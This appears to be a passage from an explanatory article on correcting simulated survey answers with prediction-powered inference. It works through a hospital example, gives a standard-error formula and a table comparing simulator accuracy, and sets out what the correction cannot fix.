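Zhou and colleagues suggest running broad comparisons with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference can combine the two kinds of data by using people's answers to measure the simulator's average error, then subtracting that error from the result from the larger simulated set.

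Suppose a hospital group wants to know what share of its staff would choose tree C over tree B. Using profiles of 10,000 staff, a simulator predicts that 70% would choose C. A random sample of 200 staff then answer the question themselves, and 55% choose C. The simulator had predicted 68% for the same 200 people.

estimate = simulated share for everyone + (real share − simulated share) in the sample
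= 70% + (55% − 68%) = 57%

The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, whatever its cause, provided that the 200 people are a random sample and the researchers didn't use their answers to build the simulator. How precise the estimate is depends on the individual errors. With n people and N simulated answers, the standard error is approximately

√(variance of (real − simulated answer) / n + variance of simulated answers / N)

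where choosing C counts as 1 and choosing B as 0. The second term is tiny because N is large. The first is small only if the simulator usually agrees with the individual person.

This table shows the standard errors for two simulators that predict the same shares but differ in how often they match individuals. The last column is for a refined estimate, which multiplies both simulated shares by the factor between 0 and 1 that makes it most precise.

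| Simulator matches the individual | 200 people alone | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% of the time | 3.5 points | 2.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 61% of the time | 3.5 points | 4.3 points | 3.4 points |

With the better simulator and the weighted correction, the estimate is as precise as one from about 360 people without a simulator. With the worse one, the simple correction is less precise than using no simulator, and the weighted correction improves precision only as much as adding about eight people would. The 61% is roughly the pairwise agreement that Kirk and colleagues found in their judgement condition. So a simulator that predicts individuals' answers poorly helps little even in estimating an average, once real answers are available to check it.

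The same approach works for a group's average preference weights. In the gradient from the estimation section, each answer contributes (o − p)x. The corrected estimate is the θ for which

average of (o_sim − p)x over all simulated answers + average of (o_real − o_sim)x over the questions people also answered = 0

### What the correction cannot repair

The correction makes the simulated result match what the sampled people would say, so any problem with the sample also affects the corrected estimate. If half of those invited give up, as nearly half did in the transplant study, the estimate describes the kind of people who finish. If people misread deep trees, the correction moves the estimate towards their misreadings.

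It also corrects an average, not the individual predictions behind it. After the correction, the hospital group knows that about 57% of its staff would choose C, but not which ones. One could apply the method to a single user by treating that user's answers as the real sample and simulating answers to thousands of other questions. But if the simulator matched the user only 61% of the time, as in the table, the simulated answers would be worth less than one extra real answer for a user who had answered 20 questions.

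Finally, a simulator's error on one set of trees may not apply to another. The simulator might be accurate about small trees but badly wrong about large ones, or about trees that test an unfamiliar variable. Once a search such as PASTEL's produces trees unlike those in the sample, researchers have to ask people about the new trees and measure the error again.
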